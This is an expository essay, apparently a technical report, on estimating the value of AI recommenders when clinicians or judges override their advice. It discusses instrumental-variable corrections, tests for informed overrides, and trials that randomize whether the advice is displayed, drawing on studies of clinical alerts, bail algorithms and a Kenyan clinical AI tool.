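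Double robustness doesn't solve this problem. In the example, the analyst knows that the probability of display is 0.50, predicts the untreated recovery rate of 0.55 exactly, and has the right adherence rate of 0.80, but the estimate is still 0.175. Double robustness protects against modeling the recorded data badly, whereas the error here arises because the sign wasn't recorded. With 100,000 patients, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.168 to 0.182 and exclude the true value.

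### Private information that does no harm

Economists faced this problem well before AI recommenders. *Bridging Methodologies* (2024), a review of the work of Joshua Angrist and Guido Imbens, quotes their starting point, that a valid instrument "is not enough to identify any average treatment effect". Angrist and Imbens added an assumption called monotonicity. For AI advice, this means that displaying a recommendation never makes an operator do the opposite of what it recommends. Under this assumption, the ratio equals the average effect among compliers.

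Recovering the average for everyone takes a different assumption. Cui and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2019), in *A semiparametric instrumental variable approach to optimal treatment regimes under endogeneity*, call it "no unmeasured common effect modifier". For patients with the same record, let $\delta(U)$ be the amount by which the display raises the probability of treatment, and $C(U)$ the contrast, both given the private information. If the display is random and works only through the action, then

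$$\frac{\bar Y_{Z=1}-\bar Y_{Z=0}}{p_1-p_0} = E[C(U)] + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}\{\delta(U),\,C(U)\}}{p_1-p_0}.$$

The correction assumes zero covariance between how much the display raises a patient's probability of treatment and how much that patient gains from treatment. In the example, the display raises the probability by 1.00 for patients without the sign, who gain 0.20, and by 0.20 for patients with it, who lose 0.20. The average increase in probability is 0.80 and the average gain is 0.10, so the covariance is 0.14 − 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.06. The ratio is therefore 0.10 + 0.06/0.80 = 0.175, which is higher than the average gain.

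The formula also shows that some informed overrides don't bias the corrected estimate. Suppose treatment adds 0.10 for everyone, so that recovery rises from 0.60 to 0.70 without the sign and from 0.40 to 0.50 with it, and operators override as before. The as-treated estimate is 0.1625, because the untreated group contains more of the sicker patients. The corrected estimate is the true effect, 0.08/0.80 = 0.10. So the correction can handle private information about how a patient will fare in general, but not about whether the treatment will work.

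Professionals often override a recommendation because of information the model lacks. For example, a doctor may withhold a drug because the patient reacted badly to it before. That earlier reaction predicts both the override and a poor response to treatment.

A zero covariance is enough to find the best rule, but Cui and Tchetgen Tchetgen's general formula for estimating the value of a given rule needs the stronger assumption that private information has no effect on how operators respond to the display. The running example doesn't need this assumption, because nobody in the hidden half gets the treatment, so that half's recovery rate supplies the baseline. Adding more forms of display doesn't remove the need for such an assumption. *Average Treatment Effect Estimation with Non-binary Instrumental Variables* (2025) extends the result to instruments with several values but still relies on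 a generalized form of the same condition.

The practical remedy is to record the information that only operators have. *Bounded, efficient and multiply robust estimation of average treatment effects* (2016) recommends collecting as many causes of the action and the outcome as possible, even when the instrument is randomized. If operators in the example had to tick a box when a patient had the sign, an analyst could compute the ratio separately for each group. It would be 0.20/1.00 = 0.20 for patients without the sign and −0.04/0.20 = −0.20 for patients with it. The average over all patients would then be 0.10, which is the correct value.

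### How operators differ from patients

Spicker and colleagues designed the correction for settings where nobody observes whether patients take their pills. A recommender's log usually contains both the advice and the operator's action, so an analyst doesn't have to infer the actions from an adherence model. This solves the measurement problem, but informed overrides still cause a selection problem. If overrides are uninformed, ordinary G-estimation on the logged actions gives 0.10 without any correction. If they are informed, it gives 0.2375 and the correction gives 0.175.

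Some logs don't record everything operators do. Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, examined a trial in 15 primary care clinics of an alert for patients with chronic kidney disease and high blood pressure. The alert recommended starting a blood pressure drug or raising the dose. Physicians overrode 59.6% of 1,243 alerts and deferred another 14.6%, and they often abandoned orders begun in the alert. But many placed matching orders elsewhere in the record system. With orders from both places counted, 49.9% of patients in the alert group received an action in line with the recommendation, compared with 34.6% under usual care. An analyst who counted only clicks in the alert would misjudge how often physicians followed it.

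Physicians in the trial also had mixed reasons for overriding the alert. Some typed a medical reason, such as "home BP excellent" or a past allergic reaction to the drug, that affected whether the treatment would help and that the alert had not accounted for. Others objected to being interrupted as they opened the patient's chart. One wrote "PLEASE ELIMINATE A BPA THAT STOPS ME FROM STARTING A VISIT" (a BPA is an alert in this system). Both kinds of reason appear under the same heading in the log. Patients can also have good private reasons for skipping medicine, such as side effects, but an operator has professional training and the authority to refuse the advice, and often examines the case in person.

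Two doctors may prescribe differently for similar patients, whereas software usually gives the same advice for the same record. If every operator always sees that advice, the factor $A^* - \rho^*$ in the corrected equation is zero for every case, and the equation reduces to 0 = 0, which holds for any value of the contrast. This happens whether the analyst substitutes the advice or its display for the prescription.

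An analyst might not notice that the equation is empty, because an inaccurate model of the advice will still produce a solution. Consider an AI that recommends treatment for everyone aged 65 or over and for nobody younger. Without treatment, the recovery rate would be 0.50 for older patients and 0.60 for younger ones. Treatment raises the rate by 0.10, and operators give it to a random 80% of the older patients and none of the younger ones. The recovery rates are then 0.58 and 0.60. An analyst who leaves age out of both the advice model and the treatment-free model will estimate the effect as (0.58 − 0.60)/0.80 = −0.025 and conclude that the treatment does harm. Adding age to the treatment-free model helps only if the analyst can predict how older patients would do untreated, either by extending the trend from younger patients or by assuming that the older patients who went untreated are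 typical.

Zhou points out that the recommendation cannot be used as an instrument when an algorithm's advice is fixed in this way. An organization that always displays fixed advice has only the variation in its operators' own decisions, and none of that variation is free of their private information. Zhou suggests sensitivity analysis where the record explains most but not all of the decisions.

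Some recommenders, such as language models that sample their answers, may give different advice on identical records. An analyst could estimate the probability of each answer by running the record through the same version many times. If the recommender always gives the same advice on the same record, the organization has to vary the display. When there are several stages, the corrected estimator needs a new coin flip to set the display at each visit. A single flip per patient is enough to estimate the deployed value over ten visits, but the display at the first visit then determines the display at every later one, so $A^* - \rho^*$ is again zero for everyone from the second visit on.

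Advice can also change what operators pay attention to, whether or not they act on it. In the blood pressure trial, physicians overrode 22.7% of all alerts by choosing "will repeat the blood pressure measurement", so the alert may have led to closer monitoring even when they overrode it. The two groups differed by only 15.3 percentage points in how often patients received a recommended action. The ratio divides by this difference, so it would multiply any such side effect by about 6.5. If extra monitoring alone lowered blood pressure by 0.5 mmHg on average, it would add about 3.3 mmHg to the estimated effect of the recommended actions. The actual size of the side effect is unclear, because the menu choice recorded an intention and physicians without the alert may have repeated measurements too. The deployed value doesn't have this problem, because any benefit from the extra attention belongs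 in it.

Finally, each patient decides about their own medicine, while one operator may handle thousands of cases and learn from them. Wang and Baiocchi allow for past advice to affect an operator's decisions even when the current advice is hidden, so cases with hidden advice may not show how operators who had never used the AI would decide.

### When overrides are close to uninformed

Some overrides do not reflect knowledge of the case. *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override* (Wang, Goh and colleagues, 2022) studied an alert at a Singapore hospital campus that asked physicians whether a patient still needed a urinary catheter. The 1,152 physicians dismissed 91.2% of 66,049 alerts. They dismissed 72.5% of all alerts in under three seconds and 13.2% in under one, hardly enough time to read the text. The average response time fell from 5.9 seconds at a physician's first alert to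 2.4 seconds at the sixtieth. Physicians who had dismissed more alerts were more likely to dismiss the next one, and differences between physicians accounted for 72% of the variation that the other variables in the statistical model left unexplained. These results suggest that dismissal depended more on the physician than on the patient.

A quick dismissal may still be informed, however. The alert returned each time a physician opened the record, until someone gave a reason or ordered the catheter's removal, and each patient set off more than 30 alerts on average. A physician who had examined the patient that morning could correctly dismiss the alert in a second. A physician can also dismiss one alert and order the removal later, so an analyst should define the action as whether the catheter came out, not as the response to a single alert.

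Workload can have a similar effect. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) distinguish two mechanisms: overload from the amount and complexity of work, and desensitization from seeing the same alert repeatedly. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, an interview study, clinicians typically reported quickly dismissing alerts that appeared at a bad moment, such as when they had opened a chart for another purpose. If the timing is unrelated to how well the treatment would work, these overrides resemble the random ones in the running example, and the correction is appropriate. The same applies to overrides that an institution imposes, such as when a clinic runs out of a drug and nobody can prescribe it.

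Override rates can differ between patients as long as overrides are uninformed among cases with the same record. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* reports that physicians in an academic emergency department overrode 63.8% of 102,887 alerts. They overrode 57.1% for patients in the most severe category and 68.6% for those in the least severe. Because severity is in the record, an analyst can account for this difference by comparing patients within each category. Residents also overrode more often than faculty physicians (64.2% against 55.9%), so the record should include who the operator was. It should also include how busy the ward was, since crowding can affect both the response to an alert and the quality of care.

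Sometimes the analyst can obtain everything that the operator saw. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) studies bail decisions in four Utah counties, where judges made the first decision from electronic files without a hearing. The files held the charges, the arresting officer's sworn statement, any criminal history that the judge looked up and, for a random group of defendants, the risk assessment with its recommendation. The researchers obtained the same materials and used a language model's internal representations to adjust for the text of the sworn statements. They argue that the assumption of no unmeasured confounding is plausible here, and their argument is much stronger than it would be for Dane County, where judges saw people in court. A judge might still remember a defendant from years before, but would have little other private information.

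Even in Utah the correction would be a poor choice. By Imai and colleagues' counts, when the recommendation was release without cash bail, judges granted such release in about 28% of cases where they saw the recommendation and 20% where they did not. Dividing by this adherence difference of 0.08 would multiply chance variation and any side effect of the display by about 13. Imai and colleagues instead adjust for the record with augmented inverse probability weighting, which doesn't require this division. This more direct method is usually better when actions are logged and overrides are uninformed. The correction is most useful when overrides are uninformed but the log of actions is incomplete, the situation it was built for, or when operators know who is sicker but not who will benefit.

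Operators in the same group may also differ in skill, as did the judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied. The correction might work for the majority, whose overrides were no better than chance, but give misleading results for the 10% who beat the algorithm.

### When the effect in followed cases is the quantity wanted

For some purposes 0.175 is the right answer. For example, a clinic that pays for each course of treatment may want to know what it gets for the money. Showing operators the advice for 500 patients leads to 400 extra treatments and 70 extra recoveries, or one extra recovery for every 5.7 extra treatments. At $100 a course, each extra recovery costs about $571. Using the effect of treating everyone would give $1,000, which is wrong as long as operators keep withholding the drug from most of the patients it would harm.

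The effect in followed cases also helps explain a disappointing trial. Wang and Baiocchi note that a null result may mean only that a tool delivers its help badly, and they propose estimating effects separately for decisions where people comply. If operators follow 5% of the advice and gain 0.20 each time, the average gain across all cases is 0.01, which a trial could easily miss. Knowing that the gain was 0.20 when operators followed the advice would give the developers a reason to work on the display before changing the model, but it would not show that the other 95% of cases would gain as much.

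An organization may want a rule for which compliers to treat, as well as an average effect. Cui and Tchetgen Tchetgen show that, under monotonicity, an analyst can learn this rule without knowing what anyone actually did. The effect of displaying the advice equals the effect among compliers multiplied by their share, so the two effects have the same direction. In the variant where 60% of patients have the sign, displaying the advice raises recovery by 0.056, so treating compliers is correct, but treating everyone would be a mistake.

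Monotonicity can fail if some operators resent the AI and do the opposite of what it recommends. For example, the display might lead operators to treat an additional 50% of all patients, raising their chance of recovery by 0.10, and to withhold treatment from another 10%, whose chance it would have raised by 0.20. The display then raises the recovery rate by 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.03 and the treatment rate by 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40. The ratio of these two changes is 0.075, which is lower than the treatment effect in either group.

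## Testing whether overrides carry information the model lacks

In the running example, the override rate is 20% whether overrides are random or depend on the bedside sign, but the corrected estimator is exact only when they are random. To choose an estimator, an analyst therefore needs separate evidence about what operators know when they override, and ordinary logs can provide some of it.

### Untreated patients with and without the display

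The simplest check compares untreated patients in the two halves. With informed overrides, the recovery rate is 0.40 among patients whose operators overrode the advice and 0.55 in the hidden half. With random overrides, both rates are 0.55. Because the display of advice was randomized, a gap suggests that operators picked out patients with a different outlook. With 1,000 patients, the check compares 100 overridden patients with 500 in the hidden half, and the gap of 0.15 has a standard error of about 0.054. A standard test would detect a gap of this size about four times in five.

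The check also requires the AI's advice in the hidden cases, so the software has to generate and log that advice without showing it. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) describe such a "shadow mode" in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, an earlier study of AI Consult, the Kenyan treatment adviser. AI Consult bases its advice on what officers type, and officers who saw its alerts learned to avoid triggering them. The share of visits in which its first response in any category was red fell from 45% to 35% among these officers, and stayed at 45–50% among the others. Red-alert visits in the two groups were therefore not comparable, even though the officers were randomized.

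Other effects of the display can hide a gap or create one. If seeing the advice led operators to watch overridden patients more closely, and this raised those patients' recovery by 0.15, the gap in the example would vanish. Wang and Baiocchi also allow for operators learning from earlier advice. If that learning led operators to treat some patients in the hidden half, the untreated patients there would be a selected group too.

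Even when none of this happens, the check tests only how patients fare without treatment. Suppose all patients in the example recover at a rate of 0.55 without treatment, and treatment raises the rate to 0.75 for patients without the sign and lowers it to 0.35 for patients with it. The followed value is still 0.65 and the deployed value is still 0.69. Untreated patients now recover at the same rate in both halves, so the check detects no difference, but the corrected estimate is still 0.14/0.80 = 0.175.

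The check can also make the opposite error, showing a gap when the corrected estimate is right. In the earlier variant where the sign predicts recovery but treatment adds 0.10 for everyone, the gap is 0.15. The true effect is 0.10 in every row below.

| What the operators' private information predicts | Untreated recovery, advice overridden | Untreated recovery, advice hidden | Corrected estimate |
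|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Only the benefit of treatment | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.175 |
| Only recovery without treatment | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Both | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.175 |

The check is therefore a poor way to tell whether the corrected estimate is right. It is more useful for ruling out methods that assume no unmeasured confounding, such as ordinary G-estimation on the logged actions, because a gap contradicts that assumption. The absence of a gap doesn't show that these methods are valid, since the as-treated estimate in the second row is also 0.175.

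Comparing treated patients across the two halves can sometimes show how overridden patients would have done with treatment. If operators in the hidden half had treated a random tenth of their patients, those patients would have recovered at a rate of 0.65 in the second row, compared with 0.725 for treated patients in the displayed half. In the example, operators in the hidden half treat nobody, so the log contains no such comparison. The direct way to find out is to enforce the advice for a random share of overridden patients.

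### Auditing decisions on identical records

Another check is whether operators' decisions predict outcomes among cases that the model cannot tell apart. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) develops a test of this for experts who make forecasts. It tests the hypothesis that, among cases with the same record, the expert's forecast is unrelated to the outcome. This would hold if the expert used only the record or added only noise to it. The procedure has four steps.

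1. Match cases into *L* pairs with records as similar as possible, using no case twice.
2. Count the expert's errors in these pairs.
3. For each pair, toss a coin and swap the expert's two forecasts if it lands heads, leaving the records and outcomes alone. Do this for all the pairs, *K* times over, to make *K* artificial datasets.
4. Calculate the share of artificial datasets with fewer errors than the real one, breaking ties at random. This share is the p-value, τ.

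If the expert knows nothing beyond the record, swapping forecasts between identical cases should not systematically increase or reduce error. If the expert knows more, most swaps will add errors, and τ will be small. One advantage of this method is that the analyst doesn't have to model how the expert makes decisions.

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three hospitals' emergency departments with acute gastrointestinal bleeding between 2014 and 2018. They treated the decision to admit a patient as a forecast that the patient would need urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, die within 30 days, or return to hospital after being sent home. The record consisted of the nine characteristics used to calculate the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard measure of risk for these patients.

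With 100 pairs, only six swaps would have changed the number of errors, five by increasing it and one by reducing it. Each of the six swaps is either made or not, which gives 64 equally likely combinations. One of these has fewer errors than the real data and six have the same number. Counting ties as half gives a p-value of 4/64, or 0.0625, close to the 0.061 that the researchers obtained from 1,000 artificial datasets. With 1,000 pairs, 42 swaps would have increased errors and two would have reduced them, and the p-value τ was below 0.001.

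The physicians evidently had useful information that the nine characteristics lacked, yet they were less accurate than the score. They admitted 86% of patients, although only about 42% had one of the adverse outcomes, and their decisions were right 55% of the time. Admitting every patient with a score above 1 would have been right 60% of the time and would have missed only slightly more patients in need. A manager who compared only these accuracy figures might automate the decision and lose the physicians' information.

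However, the amount of extra information was small. In the 44 pairs where a swap mattered, the physicians made four errors, and random swapping would have produced 44 on average. That is 40 fewer errors among 2,000 patients. The information also wasn't necessarily private in the sense used here. For example, the score leaves out whether a patient takes blood thinners, which affects the risk of bleeding, but the medical record may include it. An analyst should therefore match on everything the AI could have used before concluding that operators know something it cannot.

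The test's guarantee depends on how closely the pairs match. If the expert has no extra information, the probability of a false alarm at level α satisfies

$$P(\tau \le \alpha) \le \alpha + \{1 - (1-\varepsilon)^L\} + \frac{1}{K+1}.$$

Here ε measures how poorly the worst pair is matched. Suppose a physician with no information beyond the records admitted one patient in a pair and sent the other home. If the two records are identical, the reverse was equally likely. If they differ, one arrangement may be likelier, and ε is the largest departure from a probability of one half in any pair. When every pair is identical, ε is zero, and a test at the 5% level with 1,000 artificial datasets has a false alarm rate of at most 5.1%. With 500 pairs and an ε of only 0.001, that bound rises to about 45%. Using more pairs makes the test more sensitive, but the analyst has to match less similar cases to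 get them. In the bleeding study, the first 1,000 pairs were all identical. Few pairs would be identical in data with dozens of variables or free text, and Alur and colleagues suggest that other tests of conditional independence would probably work better there.

A bigger obstacle for AI advice is that the test assumes the decision doesn't affect the outcome. In the running example with random overrides, 65% of treated patients recover, compared with 55% of untreated patients. Given enough patients, an analyst running the audit would detect this difference and mistake the treatment's effect for operator expertise. Alur and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which their own application largely avoids because a specialist, not the emergency physician, usually decided whether an admitted patient needed urgent treatment. For treatment advice, an analyst would need an outcome that the action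 can't change, such as the result of a pre-treatment blood test that neither the operator nor the AI had seen. Even then, the audit would show only that operators knew something about the patients' condition, not that they knew who would benefit from treatment.

Later work examines when to use the expert's information. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, look for groups of cases that predictive algorithms cannot tell apart, and use human judgment to distinguish between cases within each group. They find that algorithms often beat people on average, but human judgment improves predictions for particular cases, which an analyst can identify in advance. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) turns this idea into a method that uses human input only where it improves on every feasible algorithm. An organization could use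 these methods to decide which kinds of advice operators may override, if it can find outcomes that the decisions do not affect.

### Comparing operators who receive similar cases

Many clinics and courts assign cases by rota, so different operators receive much the same mix. Any difference in their average outcomes then comes from how they handle the cases. In the running example, an operator who overrides a share *r* of the advice at random achieves an average recovery of

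$$0.65 - 0.10\,r.$$

At an override rate of 20%, the line is at 0.63. An operator who overrides 20% of the advice because of the sign achieves 0.69, 0.06 above the line. The gap is the same when the sign predicts only the benefit of treatment, so comparing operators can reveal informed overrides that comparing untreated patients misses.

If an operator never overrides, the average recovery among that operator's patients is the followed value, 0.65. If every operator sometimes overrides, the analyst can plot recovery against the override rate and extend the trend to zero. This works if all operators use the sign equally well. Those who override 10% of the advice then achieve 0.67 and those who override 20% achieve 0.69, so the line reaches 0.65 at zero. The estimate is wrong if skill is related to the override rate. For example, if operators who override 10% do so at random and achieve 0.64,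 while those who override 20% use the sign and achieve 0.69, the line reaches 0.59 instead of 0.65. The method also assumes that operators do not differ in other ways that affect recovery, such as how well they follow up their patients.

Angelova and colleagues used this kind of variation in their study of bail. Between 2016 and 2020, a large mid-Atlantic US city assigned 37,855 cases to 62 judges on a rotating schedule. Defendants' characteristics were balanced across judges, after allowing for time and shift. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 18% of its recommendations overall, including 12% of those to release and 54% of those to detain.

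Only released defendants can miss court or commit a new offence before trial, so nobody observes whether detained defendants would have done so. To estimate this, the researchers took all defendants at or below a given risk score and plotted each judge's misconduct rate against the share of these defendants the judge released. They then extended the trend to a release rate of 100% to estimate the misconduct rate if all these defendants were released. Repeating this for different scores let them compare each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If the release rates differed, a judge who agreed with the algorithm's ranking of defendants but was more lenient might look less skilled.

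The average judge's overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points (standard error 0.5), or about 15%. Ninety percent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and an estimated 69% of all judges (standard error 14 points) did worse even than random release at the same rate. Among released defendants, 15.9% committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7% if the court had released everyone. With a standard error of 1.0, that difference could be due to chance.

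They also trained a model for each group of judges to predict its decisions from the information the algorithm used. Judges who do better than their model must be adding something useful from outside the record, while those who do worse are probably adding noise. The more skilled judges did better than their model, and the less skilled did worse. The less skilled group's overrides raised misconduct by 3.5 points, and predictable misuse of the recorded information explained only about 0.7 points of that increase. An organization could build such a model from its own logs, but it would still need a credible way to estimate the outcomes of decisions that nobody made.

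These results do not show how well operators override in general. The judges usually decided from a written report before a video hearing that lasted less than five minutes, so they had less chance than a clinician to learn something new about the person. The comparison also holds each judge's release rate fixed, so it measures skill at ranking defendants and doesn't estimate what would happen if the court followed every recommendation.

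### Evidence from earlier advisers

Other studies of older tests and guidelines mostly agree that overrides tend to do harm. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), cited by Angelova and colleagues, found that hiring managers with high override rates made worse hires overall. If the managers had been like the informed operators in the running example, those who overrode more would have done better, at least until they ran out of bad recommendations to override. Abaluck and colleagues (2021) found that most departures from guidelines for atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, were not justified by measurable differences in how well treatment worked. But Finkelstein and colleagues (2022) found that physicians and their close relatives were less likely than other patients to follow medication guidelines, possibly because they knew more.

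Pressures unrelated to the case can also affect overrides. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their behavior returned to normal shortly afterwards, and misconduct rates changed little. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright) used a natural experiment in which judges received recommendations in only some cases. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases, which fits the idea that a recommendation changes what a judge risks by making a decision. A judge may follow advice to avoid blame, and in that case following or overriding it reveals little about the defendant.

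### Evidence from current AI advisers

Two studies of AI Consult in Kenya provide more recent evidence. The earlier one, by Korom and colleagues, covered 39,849 visits in 15 clinics run by Penda Health in early 2025. Penda randomly gave about half its clinicians access to the tool, and independent physicians rated a sample of 5,666 visits for errors. The main measure of overriding was whether a visit was "left in red", meaning the AI's last response on at least one aspect of the visit was still a red alert.

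At first, clinicians left 35–40% of visits in red whether or not they saw the alerts. Penda then made the software faster, refined its prompts, coached clinicians and showed them how they compared with colleagues. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians who saw the alerts and stayed at 40% among those who didn't. In the first month, clinicians with the tool made 4.3% fewer treatment errors than those without it, a difference that could be due to chance. In the main period they made 12.7% fewer (95% confidence interval 6.8 to 18.3).

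This suggests that many of the early overrides were not informed, since quality should have fallen if clinicians had been giving up informed overrides. Some overrides had mundane causes. For example, clinicians who wrote up a visit late might receive advice only after the patient had gone to collect the medicine. But Penda changed several things at once, so the study cannot isolate the effect of following more advice.

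Raters found treatment errors in 68.1% of visits where the final response on treatment was red, 54.0% where it was yellow and 33.6% where it was green. These figures include visits in shadow mode, where clinicians saw no alert. The ratings also have a weakness as evidence about private information, because the raters worked from the same written record as the AI. If a clinician rejected the advice because of something they saw but did not type, both the AI and the rater would probably count it as a mistake. Two raters of the same visit agreed only modestly better than chance on whether the treatment contained an error. OpenAI, whose model runs the tool, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

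The later randomized trial by Agweyu and colleagues included an expert review of 1,000 red alerts. The panel rated 91.8% of the AI's responses as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4.2% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. It judged the officers' decisions on whether to follow the advice justified in 28.4% of cases and unjustified in 71.6%. The 28.4% is not the share of overrides that were justified, because it is calculated over all 1,000 cases, including the 195 where officers followed the advice fully.

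These figures imply that the panel considered at least about 65% of departures from the advice unjustified. Officers departed from the advice partly or completely in 805 cases and followed it fully in 195. Even if the panel considered all 195 unjustified, the other 521 of the 716 unjustified decisions must have been departures. The figures give no such minimum for the 232 cases where officers ignored the advice completely, because the other 768 cases could account for every unjustified decision. The panel had not met the patients, so it may also have missed good reasons that nobody wrote down.

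Patients' outcomes avoid that problem, but neither study found a clear effect on them. In the earlier study, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said at follow-up that they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. The trial's clear improvements were in the diagnoses and treatment plans that officers recorded. Most patients in primary care recover whatever the officer does, so even a bad override may not affect the outcome. The two studies give good reason to doubt that most overrides were informed, but they do not show how much patients would have gained if officers had followed all the advice.

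### Differences between operators and their stated reasons

Operators vary widely around the average. Among the bail judges, release rates ranged from just above 70% to over 95%. A judge at the 90th percentile of misconduct rates had a rate 6.6 percentage points higher than one at the 10th, although part of that gap is sampling noise. Much of the difference in skill persisted. Judges whose first half of cases predicted a misconduct rate one point above the algorithm's were, on average, 0.69 points above it in the second half.

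Judges' override rates did not distinguish the good judges from the bad, and neither did their experience, gender or political party. The only clear predictor was a career in law enforcement; judges with that background were less likely to be in the skilled group. At Penda, the 10% of clinicians who acted on alerts most readily left up to 20% of visits in red at first and none later. The least responsive clinicians improved less consistently and slipped back towards the end of the study, which Korom and colleagues think may reflect general disengagement. In the Singapore study of catheter alerts, most of the otherwise unexplained variation was also between physicians.

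Organizations can rarely use this variation to evaluate individual operators. In the running example, an analyst would need outcomes for about 500 patients per operator to have an 80% chance of distinguishing an informed operator from one who overrides at random, even if the expected value of random overrides were known exactly. The bail judges had about 600 cases each, but Angelova and colleagues considered most estimates for individual judges too imprecise to rely on. They could estimate the share of judges who beat the algorithm more reliably than they could identify which judges did.

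*Learning from Disagreement* (2026) argues that each override is a valuable signal, because a clinician who weighs the advice against knowledge of the patient and rejects it reveals an expert preference that could help train the AI. That may be true when the clinician does weigh the advice, but a model trained on every override would also learn from reflexive dismissals, which were probably common in Singapore. What operators say can help separate considered overrides from reflexive ones. In a survey, the skilled bail judges attached more importance to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, while the less skilled attached more to demographic factors such as race.

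Stated reasons are hard to use as data because software usually asks for them only when an operator overrides. Suppose that operators in the running example had to explain each override, and always truthfully mentioned the sign. From the log, the analyst could identify 100 patients with the sign, all untreated and in the displayed half, but not the 25 whom operators treated or the 125 in the hidden half. With no treated patients known to have the sign, the analyst could not estimate what treatment would have done for the 100. If, before any advice appeared, operators instead noted whether each patient had the sign, the record would include it for all patients.

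The bail reports came close to this. Before the judge decided, a pretrial officer could note circumstances that the algorithm ignored, such as a perceived threat to the community, and did so in about a tenth of cases. Because these notes existed for both released and detained defendants, the researchers could check how judges used them. The notes predicted misconduct, but less skilled judges were more likely than skilled ones to release defendants who had them.

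## Randomizing whether the advice is displayed

In the running example, a coin flip determines whether an operator sees the AI's advice. An organization that runs its own recommender can often arrange this, since hiding the advice in some cases takes only a software change and a person still makes every decision. Ben-Michael and colleagues worked out what an analyst can learn from such a trial when operators may act on private information.

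### The design

The trial has four steps.

1. The software computes advice for every case.
2. Chance decides in which cases the operator sees it.
3. Nobody tells the people affected whether the operator saw it.
4. The organization records the advice, the action and the outcome.

Keeping people unaware makes it more likely that the display changes outcomes only by changing the action. The chance of display can depend on the record, as long as every kind of case can end up in either group. For example, a clinic might display the advice in 70% of urgent cases and 50% of others. The design requires no assumption about why operators act as they do.

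This design assumes that displaying advice in one case doesn't change decisions in other cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed only first arrests to make this assumption more credible. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses data from the same trial to simulate judges whose responsiveness to the score changes.

The design treats operators and software differently for a reason that *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) explains with the example of a lender. An analyst can run the software on an old loan application to see what it would have advised, but can't find out how the loan officer would have decided the same application under other conditions. The analyst can observe the consequences of the officer's decisions, but those of the software's advice only where the officer made the same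 choice.

### Operators with and without the advice

Comparing average outcomes is simple, and gives the intention-to-treat gain of 0.14 in the running example.

Ben-Michael and colleagues instead count wrong decisions, which is harder because some errors can't be observed. In their bail study, a false negative is a signature bond for someone who then gets into trouble. A false positive is cash bail for someone who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. The court never observes what people given cash bail would have done on a signature bond, so nobody can count the false positives in either group.

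The difference in false positives between the groups is still identifiable. Suppose each group has 100 arrested people, of whom 80 would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. Randomization makes this number the same in both groups, apart from chance. If the judge gives signature bonds to 60 of the 80 without the advice and to 65 with it, false positives fall from 20 to 15. The analyst doesn't know the 80 but can count the 60 and the 65, and the difference between those counts is the reduction in false positives, regardless of the unknown number.

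Let $\ell$ be the cost of a false positive relative to a false negative. With A = 1 for cash bail and Y = 1 for a good outcome, displaying the advice changes the average cost of errors by

$$\begin{aligned}&P(Y=0, A=0 \mid Z=1) - P(Y=0, A=0 \mid Z=0)\\ &\quad - \ell\,\{P(Y=1, A=0 \mid Z=1) - P(Y=1, A=0 \mid Z=0)\}.\end{aligned}$$

Every term concerns people who received signature bonds, whose behaviour the court can observe. D'Amour points out that the same quantity is a weighted combination of how often officers approve loans and how often approved loans fail, both of which lenders already monitor.

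To estimate the change, the analyst gives each case a number *W*. It is 1 for a signature bond followed by trouble, $-\ell$ for a signature bond without trouble, and 0 for cash bail. The difference in average *W* between the groups is the change in cost. Ben-Michael and colleagues make the estimate more precise with the augmented estimator, taking the display as the choice. For each group *z*, every case contributes

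$$\hat m_z(X) + \frac{1\{Z=z\}}{\hat e_z(X)}\{W - \hat m_z(X)\},$$

where $\hat e_z$ is the probability of being in that group and $\hat m_z$ is the predicted *W*. The prediction combines two models, one for whether the judge will give a signature bond and one for whether trouble will follow. As before, randomizing the display keeps the estimate unbiased even if the predictions are poor.

Counting errors this way can be misleading for medical treatments. Applied to the running example, it would class treating a patient who would have recovered anyway as a false positive, and not treating a patient who would otherwise fail to recover as a false negative. With equal costs and informed overrides, the results are:

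| Way of deciding | Average recovery | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Operators alone | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Advice always followed | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Advice displayed, overrides allowed | 0.69 | 0.59 |

The ranking is reversed because the measure counts an error whenever operators withhold treatment from a patient with the bedside sign and that patient fails to recover, even though treatment would have made recovery less likely. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge that the right decision may depend on both potential outcomes, but they use only one because using both generally requires stronger assumptions. The measure suits loans better, since a loan that nobody made cannot default. Comparing average outcomes is safer for treatments that can do harm.

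### Bounding the followed value

Operators don't always follow the advice in either half of the trial, but they follow it often enough in the displayed half to give useful bounds on the followed value. Of the 500 patients in that half, 400 received treatment and 305 of those recovered. The other 100 went untreated, so nobody knows how many of them would have recovered with treatment. The followed value is therefore between 305/500 = 0.61, if none would have, and 405/500 = 0.81, if all would have.

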